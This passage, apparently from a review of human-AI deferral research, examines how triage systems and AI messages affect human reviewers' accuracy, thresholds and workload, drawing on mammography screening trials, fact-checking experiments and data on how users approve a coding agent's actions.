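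They developed this method because the simpler ones gave poor control. When they tried to reach a coverage of 20% on CIFAR-100 by adding a penalty to the training loss, a penalty weight of 1 produced a coverage of 0% and a weight of 50 produced 100%. Searching between those weights did not converge on 20%. Another common method is to train without a limit, rank the test cases by their deferral scores and move the threshold until the desired share goes to people. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this requires all the cases to be available before the system decides the first. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also moved the threshold on versions of one method that they had trained for different coverages, and each version gave a different curve of accuracy against coverage. An accuracy figure obtained by moving the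 threshold to a given workload may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of a system trained for that workload.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy drops when work is divided evenly, using real experts' labels for tissue images. The three experts were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of the images, and the classifier on 82%. With about a quarter of the images going to the classifier and no limits on individuals, the best expert received 46% of all images and the system's accuracy was 97.42%. With an even division, that expert received 26% and accuracy was 96.35%. In a test with only the two weaker experts, accuracy was 90.13% without limits and 89.69% with an even division.

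On images of mouse bone labelled by eight people, dividing the cases evenly gave better results than setting no limits. The experts' accuracy differed somewhat between the training and test images, and the system without limits sent too many cases to whoever had done best in training. Sharing the work evenly can protect a department against a change in its experts, though in the other tests it made results worse by about a point or less. The protection is limited because the shares are fixed in training, so a department that loses a radiologist has to retrain the system.

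### Scarce reviewers who make mistakes

Lykouris and Weng model a limited supply of reviewers but assume that they never make mistakes. Most work on learning to defer allows for human mistakes but assumes that people have unlimited time. DeCCaF and *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* account for both mistakes and limited capacity, but neither includes a queue, and both assume that people are as accurate with a full workload as with a light one.

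Instead of raising the threshold, the department with two radiologists missing could ask the other two to read all 400 medium and hard scans at twice their usual speed. If their accuracy stayed the same, the department would get 944 scans a day right, compared with 930 under the higher threshold. Each percentage point of accuracy lost to haste would mean four fewer correct answers a day, so working faster is worthwhile only if they lose less than 3.5 points, even before counting fatigue from the double load. In Lykouris and Weng's model, faster reading is always an improvement, because it shortens the queue and never causes an error. DeCCaF takes the limit of 100 scans each as given, so it cannot compare the two plans. The department would need to measure how its radiologists' accuracy changes with their pace.

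## How people judge a case when they know the AI passed it on

A radiologist who works behind a deferral system knows that the AI did not decide the scans she receives, and she may also see what it predicted. Most evaluations of deferral systems assume that neither piece of information affects her answer. Researchers collect people's answers to a set of cases without any AI, choose a deferral rule, and use the recorded human answer wherever the rule defers. This method is popular because researchers can test any number of rules with one set of records.

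Let s be whatever the system shows with a case, such as a label or a prediction. Let q(x) be the person's accuracy on case x with no AI involved, and let q(x, s) be their accuracy on x when s is on the screen. The no-reaction premise is that q(x, s) equals q(x). If the premise is false, switching the system on itself changes the expert, so q(x) is out of date from the first day.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, relied on the premise when they estimated the accuracy of CoDoC, a deferral system for medical screening. CoDoC accepts an existing diagnostic AI's answer when the AI's confidence score falls within certain ranges, and sends the other cases through the clinic's usual procedure without AI. The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. For each deferred case,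 the researchers looked up what the human readers had decided at the time. With one setting, the combination found 68.3% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.9% of the other women, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the readers alone. The combination also needed 1.4 fewer readings per woman.

Those readers had read every mammogram, including the easy ones, and no AI had passed any to them. The estimate applies to a live clinic only if readers who see just the deferred mammograms would judge them as the earlier readers did. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical when it announced the work.

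### What a deferral message does to accuracy

Dvijotham and two others from the CoDoC team had already helped test the premise in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021). The study used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI scored each photograph, and the system deferred those with scores in an uncertain middle range. The researchers gave 80 deferred photographs to 198 online participants, who said whether each contained an animal. Half of the photographs did, and the AI was right about exactly half of the 80. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

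| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are derived from averages in the paper. Learning that the AI had deferred improved people's accuracy, while seeing its prediction reduced it.

Seeing the AI's prediction without a deferral label did harm because it lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong more than it raised it when the AI was right. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right, but fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on those it got wrong, which is worse than chance. People who had not seen the prediction gave the same answer as the AI on about 70% of the photographs it got right, but on only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's minds. If seeing the prediction persuaded one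 in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, accuracy would rise by about 5 points where it was right and fall by about 9 where it was wrong, which is close to the observed changes.

Whether showing the AI's prediction helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right about the cases it defers. With gains and losses of this size, showing it would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of them. The researchers had fixed this share at 50%.

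The researchers suggest that the deferral message helped because people inferred that the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they did not record how long anyone took. Participants also saw the message on only half of the photographs, so it singled those out. In a working deferral system, every case that reaches a person has been deferred, and a message shown on all of them may soon stop drawing extra attention.

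### Clinicians who treated too few patients

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present, then chose antibiotics, diuretics, steroids, any combination of these, or no treatment.

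Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI, then six more with AI scores for the three conditions. Of the clinicians, 125 saw all the scores, while the other 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses. They also withheld a few correct scores, because no real system would choose perfectly. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the second group could not see.

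| | No AI | AI's score shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition present but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Hiding the misleading scores eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. For every 100 patients with one of these conditions, about 11 more went untreated for it than when no AI was involved. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

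Diagnostic accuracy was nearly the same, at 63% and 62%, but clinicians missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms. An engineer who tracked only the 0-1 loss on diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the no-reaction premise held.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and crowded out the others. The clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, as Bondi's explanation predicts, but any extra effort did not prevent the missed treatments.

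The deferral message seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used AI before. The share of present conditions left untreated was 13 points higher with the message than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians saw the message. The experienced clinicians were also older on average, and more of them were physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI. If experience with AI does explain it, a department's q(x, s) would change over the first months of use, and measurements from the launch would be too pessimistic.

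### Why the message helped in one study and hurt in the other

In the Serengeti task, each photograph had one question, so "AI model deferred" was either the only information from the AI or a comment on its single prediction. The clinicians, however, saw the message beside scores for other conditions in the same patient. When a tool rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor can easily take the missing score as a weak "no". Jabbour and colleagues cite this difference between the experiments as a reason results from single questions may not carry over to patients with several possible conditions.

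The studies also had different baselines. The clinicians judged their first three patients before anyone had mentioned an AI, so their study tested the no-reaction premise directly, although practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison because the order was fixed. Bondi's participants had all learned about the AI and practised with it before they judged any test photographs, so 58.4% is their accuracy without a message, not their accuracy without knowledge of the AI. The experiment shows that wording matters, but it cannot show whether people with the best message did better or worse than people who had never heard of the system.

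The results may also differ across tasks. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their findings would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better with the deferral label, but the effects of the messages combined differently for them.

The invented department from earlier sends its medium and hard scans, 40% of the total, to a radiologist and expects to be right on 94.4% of all scans. If her accuracy on deferred scans fell by 7 points, as the clinicians' treatment accuracy did, the department would be right on 91.6%, which means 280 more errors in 10,000 scans. If it rose by 3.5 points, as in the Serengeti, the department would be right on 95.8%. Neither figure is a forecast for radiology. But in the first case she would be right on 85% of medium scans, the same as the AI, and still more accurate than it on hard ones, so a new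 deferral rule could not recover any of the loss, though a better message might.

### Predicting accuracy from the probability on the screen

Testing every possible message on people would take too long. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose to measure people's reactions once and calculate the rest. Their method applies to questions with two answers, such as whether a statement is true. Let θ be the AI's probability that the statement is true, adjusted so that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 really are true. Let V(θ) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see θ. (This V is unrelated to the V(w) in the section on fatigue.) The AI alone is right with probability max(θ, 1 − θ), so a system that shows people its probability should leave a statement to them when

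V(θ) ≥ max(θ, 1 − θ)

This is the usual deferral rule, except that it uses the accuracy of people who have seen the AI's output. That accuracy reflects any laziness, stubbornness or misplaced trust the output causes. Economists call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer who knows it doesn't need a theory of why people react as they do.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 online participants each check 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with a probability from GPT-4o beside each one. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on the probability the AI gave. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right on 62% of statements, compared with 50% for the AI. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they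 had copied its answer.

People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with θ = 1 than on one with θ = 0.5. This only modestly worsened the information they gathered. The larger problem was overconfidence in their own research, since 29% of the statements they marked as certainly false were true. According to the researchers' model, correcting that overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

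The method relies on a strong assumption to predict accuracy under a new policy: people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. If the system hides its individual estimates and tells people only the average for the statements it sends them, say 0.57, their accuracy should be V(0.57). In a second experiment, 2,000 new participants worked under five policies, and the researchers compared the results with predictions from the first experiment.

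| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | One average for all their statements | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three averages: low, middle or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

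Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. In the top two rows, the AI decided more than half of the statements and its accuracy was known in advance, so a close match was easier to achieve. The fourth row is a harder test. V predicted that people would be right 73% of the time when they saw the low average (0.24), and they were. For the high average (0.81), it predicted 79% and they were right 78% of the time. Predictions based on how people did on the same kinds of statement without the AI's estimates would have been 61% and 74%.

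V fails most clearly in the bottom row, where people who saw no individual estimates did better than it predicted. This is probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. V(0.65) describes statements the AI is unsure about, but these participants received a mix of easy and hard ones.

The premise also affects predictions for untried policies. Suppose the AI automatically labels statements as true when θ is above 0.58 and sends people the rest without its estimates. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would get 65.3% of those right, while the no-reaction premise implies 61.2%. The predictions differ because people would know that fewer of the remaining statements were true. The next section covers this reaction to the base rate.

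In this setting, showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A department with a similar V could hide the prediction, lose almost nothing, and avoid the harm that Bondi and colleagues found.

### When V would stop being stable

V is useful only while people keep reacting to a given probability in the same way, and a change in wording could alter their reaction. The researchers always presented the AI's output as a number, so that no phrase could sway people by itself. In the Serengeti experiment, half of the photographs contained an animal whichever message came with them. If accuracy depended only on that probability, the deferral label would have made no difference, but it raised accuracy by 3.5 points. A hospital that estimated V with numbers on the screen would have to check V again before replacing the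 numbers with "the model defers to you".

Another threat is overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows. Suppose a radiologist notices exactly the same features as the AI. Her accuracy then depends on why the system reports a given number. If it reports 0.5 because a scan is ambiguous, she will be right half the time. If 0.5 is the average for a group of scans, half positive and half negative, and the AI is certain about each one, she will be right every time. The fact-checkers' judgments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, at 0.13 to 0.20 after controlling for whether the statement was true. Two readers of the same scan may overlap far more, and so would a fact-checker who consulted her own chatbot.

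A change of staff also shifts V, though this may matter less for the choice of policy. The researchers split their first group of participants by performance on early statements. Under the best common policy, the stronger half would be right on 76.5% of statements and the weaker half on 74.0%. A separate policy for each half would add only 0.3 points to either figure. People differed in accuracy, but they became less accurate than the AI at similar AI probabilities.

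People may also learn what the AI's reported numbers mean. Because people gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, a designer might exaggerate them, for example by reporting 1 whenever θ is at least 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people kept reacting to each number as before. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with unexaggerated estimates. A typical session in the first experiment lasted 44 minutes, too short to show how people would treat the AI after a year of using it.

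A better AI could also change how people react. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, but kept the human responses from 2024. Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best policy still sent 13.9% to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but raised accuracy only to 86.7%. The calculation assumes that someone who reads "0.6" from Sol would search as hard, and trust the number as much, as someone who read it from GPT-4o two years before. Nobody has repeated the experiment with people to test this assumption.

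### Reviewers who have used the AI for months

Some of the few published figures on how supervision changes with long use come from coding agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before each action. Unlike a deferral system, it asked about routine actions as well as doubtful ones.

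In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervise the agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, interprets the gradual rise as growing trust but adds that some users may just have been slow to change a default setting they disliked. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. So experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often while the agent worked. Counting only approvals would make them look less careful. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

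Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to run an action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. The same people can evidently review closely when the question seems worth the effort. The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. We also can't estimate q(x) from it, because nobody knows how many of those approvals were mistakes.

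The same post describes an experiment that does measure mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not that it concerned permission requests. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

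If repeated requests caused that decline, it is steeper in relative terms than most of the fatigue effects described earlier. But testers who clicked through without reading would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Dangerous commands were extremely rare, which may lower vigilance whether or not the reviewer is tired. And Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

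Users can also change which decisions reach them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. Coverage rose because the reviewers rewrote the deferral rule, without an engineer first comparing q(x) with c(x). A radiologist usually cannot reconfigure the software that sends her scans, but she can approve its suggestions without looking. This has much the same effect but does not show up in the settings. Unlike a lasting loss of skill, this kind of inattention can end by the next day, so a department that finds her accuracy has dropped needs to know which one caused the drop.

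## How removing easy cases changes what people see and expect

An AI that keeps the easy cases changes a radiologist's work even if she never sees its output. The scans that reach her are harder than before, which lowers her average accuracy but does not change q(x) as long as x records how hard each scan is. A larger share of them also show disease. This can make q(x) wrong, because people may judge the same scan differently depending on how often they expect to find disease.

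### The same reader with fewer scans

Suppose a screening programme takes 10,000 scans, 60 of which show cancer. The AI clears 7,000 of them, including three that show cancer, and a radiologist reads the other 3,000. The base rate among the scans she sees rises from 0.6% to 1.9%.

When she read everything, her sensitivity (the share of cancers she found) was 85% and her specificity was 95%. She found 51 cancers and raised 497 false alarms, so about 9% of her alarms were real. If both rates stayed fixed for the remaining 3,000 scans, she would find about 48 cancers and raise 147 false alarms, so 25% of her alarms would be real.

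Her specificity would fall, though, because the AI mostly clears scans that she rarely flagged. Suppose she used to raise false alarms on 2% of the cancer-free scans it now clears. That accounts for 140 of her 497 false alarms. The other 357 came from the 2,943 cancer-free scans that still reach her, so her specificity on that group was always about 88%. Only 12% of her alarms will now be real, and her overall accuracy will drop from 95% to 88%, although she reads each scan as she did before.

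### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell positive cases from negative ones from their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes. In its simplest version, every scan gives the reader some degree of suspicion. The suspicion aroused by cancers and by healthy scans follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and she recalls the woman for further tests if it exceeds her threshold. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas. Let H be the share of positive cases she flags and F the share of negative cases she flags, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

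- ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: t = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

With H = 0.85 and F = 0.05, the radiologist has d′ = 2.68 and t = 0.30. If t falls, she finds more cancers and raises more false alarms. If d′ rises while t stays the same, she makes fewer errors of both kinds.

The best threshold depends on the base rate, π, and on how bad each error is:

best t = (1 / d′) · ln[ ((1 − π) / π) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

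At a base rate of 0.6%, her threshold of 0.30 is best if a missed cancer is as bad as about 73 false alarms. With the same weighting, raising the base rate to 1.9% lowers the best threshold to −0.13. If she adopts that threshold and her d′ stays at 2.68, her sensitivity rises to 93% and her specificity falls to 89%. On the 3,000 scans, she finds four or five more cancers and raises about 186 more false alarms than with the old threshold.

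This reduces her total loss by about a fifth if each miss counts as much as 73 false alarms. But her unweighted accuracy falls from 94.8% to 88.8%, so an engineer tracking 0-1 loss would conclude that she had become much worse. If the engineer sent her fewer scans as a result, the base rate could rise again and her threshold could fall further.

The calculation assumes that the AI's sorting gives her information she cannot see for herself. If the AI removed exactly the scans that look most normal to her, a remaining scan of a given appearance would be no more likely to show cancer than before, and she should keep her threshold the same. The AI's evidence probably overlaps partly with hers, so the best change is smaller than the one calculated above. But she cannot tell how much smaller just from noticing that she is finding more cancers.

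Removing obvious positives should have the opposite effect. If a fraud system blocks the most obvious frauds by itself, analysts see fewer frauds among the remaining cases. They should then need more evidence before calling something fraud, so they should raise fewer false alarms and miss more frauds.

### What happens when positive cases are rare

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images for a target were more likely to miss it when targets were rarer. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

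*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Low base rates raised people's thresholds by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift, but did not reliably change their ability. The average is probably too high, because the small studies tended to have the largest shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The experiments also compared base rates at least 25 percentage points apart. Going from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds of a positive case by 49, whereas the change in the invented programme only triples them.

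Radiologists show the effect in their own work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough to keep the cancer rate near 1%. Six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

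The scans were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the change, and a lower threshold cannot explain all of it. In the bell-curve model, if a reader had gone from finding 70% of cancers to 88% only by lowering her threshold, her false alarm rate would have risen from 20% to about 42%. The laboratory readers also seem to have been better at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, perhaps because they had no clinic to run, although 100 scans are too few to be sure.

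*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a departure from the model in the opposite direction. Three radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms, half with cancer, without being told the proportion. The original screening of these women had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%, while the new readers reached 81% and 67%. A lower threshold alone would have reduced specificity only to about 94%. The rest of the drop may have occurred because the new readers could not see earlier mammograms or the patient's history. They were also different people from the original readers. The study therefore supports a shift towards recalling more women, but the size of the change it found is a poor basis for predicting the effect of triage.

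### How people find out that the base rate has changed

The Swedish readers apparently worked out that cancer was common without being told. In other settings, people don't adjust unless somebody tells them whether their answers are right. Lyu and colleagues asked 21 people, mostly laboratory technologists, to pick out blast cells, which are abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, participants raised their thresholds if they received feedback after every image, but hardly changed them otherwise. Novices showed the same pattern, with larger shifts. Readers may learn from a plain case of cancer without feedback because they can be sure of the answer, which they can't be with an ambiguous cell.

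How quickly q(x) goes out of date after a department introduces triage depends partly on how radiologists learn the new base rate. A screening radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for years, so if she relies on such feedback, she may keep her old threshold for a long time. If the department announces the new base rate, she may change her threshold the same day. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which stating the base rate shifted people's thresholds even without feedback.

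A radiologist may also keep the same threshold when she moves from one list to the next. In the blood-cell experiment, people completed a block with few blast cells and with feedback. They remained reluctant to report blasts in the next block, which had no feedback, even though half of its cells were blasts. Similarly, if a radiologist reads AI-selected scans in the morning, she could be too ready to recall women from an ordinary list in the afternoon.

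Some judgments shift the other way. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues that Lyu and colleagues describe, participants sorted dots into blue and not blue without feedback. As blue dots became rare, they began to call more of the purplish ones blue. People did the same with unethical research proposals. Content moderation is somewhat similar, because moderators have no equivalent of a pathology report to confirm whether a post is abusive. If an AI removes the obvious abuse, moderators might become stricter about what remains instead of missing more of it. The evidence for this reversal in visual search is weak, but *Hip fracture or not* found a similar one among novices. They were more inclined to report a fracture when 20% of X-rays showed one than when 80% did, while experts were more reluctant to.

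### Screening programmes that sort mammograms with AI

Four large European studies have measured what happens when an AI sorts real screening mammograms:

- **Sweden:** the MASAI trial, whose final results Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report, used AI to send each scan to one reader or two. As Lund University explains, the AI also marked suspicious findings for them.
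- **Denmark:** the Capital Region's programme, which *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* describes, gave likely-normal scans to one senior radiologist. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.
- **Germany:** in the PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged some scans as normal, but radiologists still read them.
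- **Spain:** in a trial led from Córdoba, no radiologist read the low-risk scans. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the total.

The table compares screening with and without AI. The figures for the first three countries come mainly from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The Swedish recall rates are interim results listed in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, and the Spanish figures come from the trial's abstract on cancer.fr.

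| Country | Low-risk scans | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | One reader | 5.1 → 6.1 | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Denmark | One reader | 7.0 → 8.2 | Down by about 20.5% |
| Germany | Tagged "normal", still read | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.83% → 3.74% |
| Spain | No human reader | 6.3 → 7.3 | Up by 14.8% |

All four programmes found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but recalls went in different directions. The Spanish result is the most informative about judgment, because recalls rose although readers no longer saw every scan. Readers cannot recall a woman whose scan they never see, so recalls would have stayed level or fallen if they had judged the remaining scans as before. The rise suggests that they judged the same kinds of scans differently.

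The trial cannot show why. A higher base rate should lower readers' thresholds, but the readers also had the AI's support, which could have drawn their attention to findings they would otherwise have passed over. Recalls increased only for ordinary digital mammograms, although the AI cut the workload by 62% for those and by 66% for tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers. If a higher base rate had the same effect on every reading, recalls should have increased for both types of image.

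Simulations of triage had suggested that recalls would fall. When the German researchers recalculated their results as if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, recalls were 15.0% lower than in the control group. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled having a single person read the scans the AI classifies as negative, and estimated a fall of 12.2%. Like the CoDoC estimate, these calculations assume that readers don't react to the change, so they leave out any effect of changed expectations. The countries, software and workflows differ too much to attribute the whole gap between the German simulation and the Spanish trial to human behaviour. Still, one would expect an error of this kind if the assumption is false.

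An earlier simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, made the same assumption with 2,652 old mammograms. Halving the reading workload left the average area under the readers' ROC curves unchanged. That measure summarises ability across all thresholds, so it would not show a shift in the readers' threshold even in a live trial.

The Swedish and Danish programmes divide cases into lists with different base rates rather than removing them. Thresholds should then fall on the high-risk list and rise on the low-risk one. In the invented programme, the 7,000 low-risk scans contain three cancers. If one radiologist read these scans as a separate list, with the same ability as before and the same weighing of missed cancers against false alarms, her best threshold would be so high that she would find only about half of any cancers there. The department should therefore not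 count on her as a strong safeguard against the AI's misses.

Evidence from a very different task suggests that people often miss extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

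RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that false alarms in Denmark fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened. Higher thresholds on the low-risk list could have contributed, as could having one reader instead of two for about 70% of the scans, choosing senior radiologists for the low-risk list, or using AI support on the other list. The study also compared women screened before the change with women screened after it.

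MASAI avoids that last problem because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two arrangements. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, and sensitivity was higher with AI. HealthDay (2026) reports that interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results are favourable for the programme as a whole, but they cannot separate the effect of harder cases from the effect of changed judgment. Readers could have become more cautious on one list and less cautious on the other, leaving overall specificity the same.

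Of the studies in this section, the one by Evans and colleagues comes closest to separating the two effects, because radiologists from the same practice read the same scans at two base rates. A department could adapt this method by inserting known scans into both an ordinary list and an AI-selected one. To isolate the effect of the base rate, it would have to hide the AI's marks on both lists, because the marks can also change how people read. When readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues went through the cancer-rich set again with AI scores calibrated for ordinary screening, their specificity recovered from 67% to 86% and their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. The AI scores therefore countered the effect of the high base rate by moving readers back towards how they read in ordinary screening.

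### The strain of seeing only hard cases

Removing the easy cases also removes the quickest ones. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on those where the AI warned of a possible missed cancer. The scans tagged normal were easier and the radiologists could see the tags, so these times cannot separate the two effects either. Scans tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds, and the rest took 67. Removing the normal ones would therefore save about 43% of reading time, although they made up 56.7% of the scans. A radiologist who still read the same number of scans a day, all from the remaining group, would need about 31% more time. If the department did not allow for this, she would have to hurry or work longer.

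For content moderators, the remaining cases may be disturbing as well as difficult. Suppose a moderator reviews 400 posts a day, of which 5% are disturbing. If an AI clears most of the harmless posts and the share rises to 20%, the moderator still reviews 400 posts a day, but 80 of them are disturbing instead of 20. An AI that removed the most graphic posts without human review would instead reduce the number of disturbing posts the moderator sees.

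*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed moderators about how often they saw content that distressed them, and 28.7% said daily. On the survey's scales, this group scored about 4.5 points higher for psychological distress than those who saw such content weekly or monthly, and about 8.7 points higher for secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. The paper calls this a dose–response effect, but moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with less. General wellbeing did not differ between the groups.

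The survey collected each moderator's answers only once, so it cannot show that the content caused the distress. Moderators who were already distressed may have found more of what they saw upsetting. The survey also did not measure moderators' accuracy, and a moderator can be suffering while q(x) stays the same. A platform that monitors only accuracy would not notice the harm until the moderator leaves and the deferral rule has to adapt to a replacement.

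## Skills that grow or fade with the cases people are given

A deferral rule determines who handles each case, and therefore what people practise on. Over months, this can change how accurately they work. People usually call the harm "deskilling", but they use the word for three different problems. A radiologist can lose a skill because she no longer uses it, which is how *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines the word. A trainee may never acquire the skill because the AI already handles the scans she would have learned on. And a radiologist can keep her skill but look less carefully because she is used to an AI catching what she misses.

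All three leave q(x) lower than it could be, but the remedies differ. If a department switches the AI off and the radiologist's accuracy recovers at once, she had been making less effort. If it recovers over months, she had probably lost some skill and regained it through practice. A trainee who never learned to read such scans needs teaching.

### An argument from the control room

The classic argument that automation erodes skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. Its premise is that people keep a skill by using it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. The timing behind those adjustments gets worse without use, so an expert who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the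 plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

The next premise is that automation takes this routine work away, leaving people to watch the machine and do whatever its designers could not automate. The last is that operators have to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) similarly predicts that the first generation of doctors who work with AI will lose less skill than later ones.

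The last premise fits deferral well, since the rule sends people the cases that the AI handles badly. The middle premise fits only partly, because a radiologist who receives deferred cases may still read scans all day, and Bainbridge herself notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice.

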